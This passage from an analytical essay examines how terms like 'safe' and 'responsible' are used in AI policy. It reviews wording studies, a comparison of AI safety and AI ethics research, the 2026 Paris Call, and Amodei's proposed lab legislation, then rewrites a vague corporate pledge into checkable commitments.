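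The two results are compatible, because one team changed the name of the whole technology and the other changed how sentences described it. But the second result is some evidence against LaCroix and colleagues' claim that human-like terms make the public overrate AI. Inie and colleagues measured trust, though, and people might overestimate what a system can do without trusting it more. Both studies also date from before most people had much experience with AI agents, and that experience may have made people more or less sensitive to wording.

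Neither experiment tested the words "safe", "aligned" or "responsible", and neither asked officials to make a decision. Because these are words of praise, their effects could be larger than those of choosing between "algorithm" and "AI", or smaller if people expect companies to praise themselves. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing whether new definitions improve people's understanding before anyone promotes them. The same test could include the old words with little extra work.

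### Shared problems under different names

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest keeping the existing names and looking for problems that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study. They describe four ways the two communities deal with each other: attacking, ignoring, coexisting without engaging, and what they call "critical bridging", which means looking for joint work while being open about disagreements. A shared vocabulary makes it easy to coexist without engaging. Two groups can attend the same conference on responsible AI, speak in parallel sessions and go home with their research unchanged.

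To find common problems, they collected 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The ethics half, 1,770 papers, came from the two main conferences on the subject. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the other 1,780 came from an earlier review and from a search of work by 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. Sorting papers mainly by source avoids the sorting problem in Silva and Oduro's count.

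Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then listed 60 risks that ethics papers discuss and 56 that safety papers discuss. One of them read every paper's title and abstract and gave the paper up to three labels, first from its own field's list and then from both lists together. An ethics paper that fitted a label from the safety list, or a safety paper that fitted one from the ethics list, counted as an overlap. They did the same for proposed solutions.

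They highlight seven areas of overlap among the risks:

- AI decisions that nobody can explain
- badly specified requirements for what a system should do
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that meet conditions different from those in their training data
- deliberate misuse

The most striking overlap among the solutions was in methods for learning what people value. Both communities work on this, though safety researchers more often call it reward modelling.

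Researchers can share a problem and still want different things from the solution. Ethics papers tend to treat an explanation of a system's decision as something owed to the person it affects, so that someone can answer for a mistake. Safety papers more often treat it as a way to prevent the mistake. The same difference appears when a system is used in a new setting. If a hospital in Leeds buys software trained on scans from Boston, a safety researcher would probably ask how much its accuracy falls, and an ethics researcher whether it falls further for some patients than for others. They could answer both questions with the same set of Leeds scans, without having to decide whether the project was about safety.

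Other subjects are studied almost entirely by one field. Safety researchers rarely use participatory methods, for example, and ethics researchers have not worked on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the language of the two sets of papers year by year and found that it was converging, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making everybody's prose sound the same.

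The study is better evidence that common ground exists than of its extent. A category as broad as "weak governance" would probably connect AI research even with research on banking. A second reader might also have labelled many of the papers differently, and abstracts reveal little about how deeply a paper covers a subject. Still, the overlaps are specific enough to be useful to a funder, and they are larger than the two communities' rare co-authorship would suggest. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI already tries to bring the two communities together.

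The objection to this approach is that it works only on problems the two communities share. Publishing a model for anyone to download lets independent researchers examine it for bias, but it also lets criminals remove its safeguards. A joint research project on benchmarks won't help decide whether to publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set such conflicts aside. They accept that confrontation may sometimes be better than a compromise that weakens regulation or shields companies from scrutiny, and they ask for a taxonomy of disagreements to establish where cooperation should end and negotiation begin.

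### The Paris Call and Amodei's proposals

The fourth remedy is to promise particular actions instead of describing conduct as safe or responsible. On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 politicians, company leaders and researchers in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries that signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

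The Call is much more concrete than the statement Olson criticised 21 months earlier. According to ABC Color, developers promise to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to help qualified independent experts assess the models, and to have a way of shutting them down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

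But the text promises outside testing only "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported, and doesn't specify who decides when that is. A company could refuse a test as inappropriate and still claim to have kept its word. It should be easier to check whether the repository exists, but without a deadline nobody can say that it is late. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

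The wording about responsibility is even looser. In a post in French, Macron named three priorities, the third of which was to *responsabiliser* the people who develop models. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates this as "holding those who develop models accountable". The French verb usually means something milder, closer to giving people responsibility or making them aware of it. The translation is therefore about answering for past harm, while the French is about future conduct. In the Call, governments promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, so who must answer for such harm remains unsettled for now.

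In the same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, legislation for the most advanced laboratories. The legislation would require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and make companies wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

| | Paris Call | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|
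| **Status** | Signed by six countries and ten companies | One chief executive's plan for a law |
| **Outside testing** | "Where appropriate" | A legal requirement |
| **Waiting period** | None | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| **If a company fails to comply** | No sanctions announced | Government could block risky training |

Amodei's proposals do much better on the falsifying-event test, because a company that used a new model to develop its successor after 30 days would plainly have broken such a law. Legislators would still have to replace "perhaps 60 to 90 days" with one number and define a "much stronger" model. Anthropic has found that kind of definition difficult in its own responsible scaling policy.

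Judging the Call only by its precision would be unfair, because sixteen parties had to accept it, while only Amodei had to accept his essay. Anthropic signed the vaguer text, and it has promised to wait a much shorter time than Amodei recommends. If Macron had insisted on a deadline for outside testing, fewer parties might have signed, or none. The Call may also lead to something firmer, as its supporters hope, because it gives governments and companies a list of things to negotiate.

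When a proposal is specific, so are the objections to it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge could be true even of a rule that is easy to check. A 60-day wait does less harm to a company that is ahead than to one trying to catch up, and a large laboratory can afford assessments that a small one can't. But precise wording at least lets Sacks and Amodei argue about who would gain from a particular number of days, which they couldn't do if the rule said only "where appropriate".

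### One sentence rewritten

The same remedy can be tried on the invented sentence from a company's website: "We are committed to responsible innovation in partnership with our stakeholders." Suppose the company sells software that ranks applications for social housing. A version that says who does what, by when and checked by whom might read:

> By 1 March each year, twenty housing applicants, chosen at random, will send our head of product a list of the changes they want. She will publish an answer to each request by 1 May. We will not release a new version while twelve or more of the twenty object to it. The city auditor will inspect our release records every June and publish any breach, and we will repay the city one month's fees for each breach.

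"Stakeholders" now means twenty people with no financial tie to the company, and "partnership" now means the power to delay a release. Outsiders can learn of a breach through the auditor, and a breach leads to a refund. If the head of product publishes nothing by 1 May, an applicant can point to the missed deadline.

The new version also loses the requirement, part of responsible innovation in its original sense, that innovators think about effects nobody has complained of yet. For example, the applicants might not think of people who never apply because they have heard that a computer decides. The company could add a promise to publish a yearly list of possible harms, but it would be hard to write a test for whether anyone had thought about the list properly.

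Some vagueness remains. The company might call a major change a "patch" and say that it had released no new version. The city could prevent this by defining a version as any change that alters the order of more than one application in a hundred, but the two would then have to agree on which applications to compare. Each definition leaves less to argue about, and at some point the city will decide that the remaining disagreement isn't worth settling.

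The company's lawyers would probably prefer the original, because no court is likely to find that the company has broken it. The rewritten version would leave the company in debt to the city every time someone misses a step, a risk that a competitor avoids by keeping the old sentence on its website. A company would have little reason to volunteer for this, but the city could ask for it in the contract.
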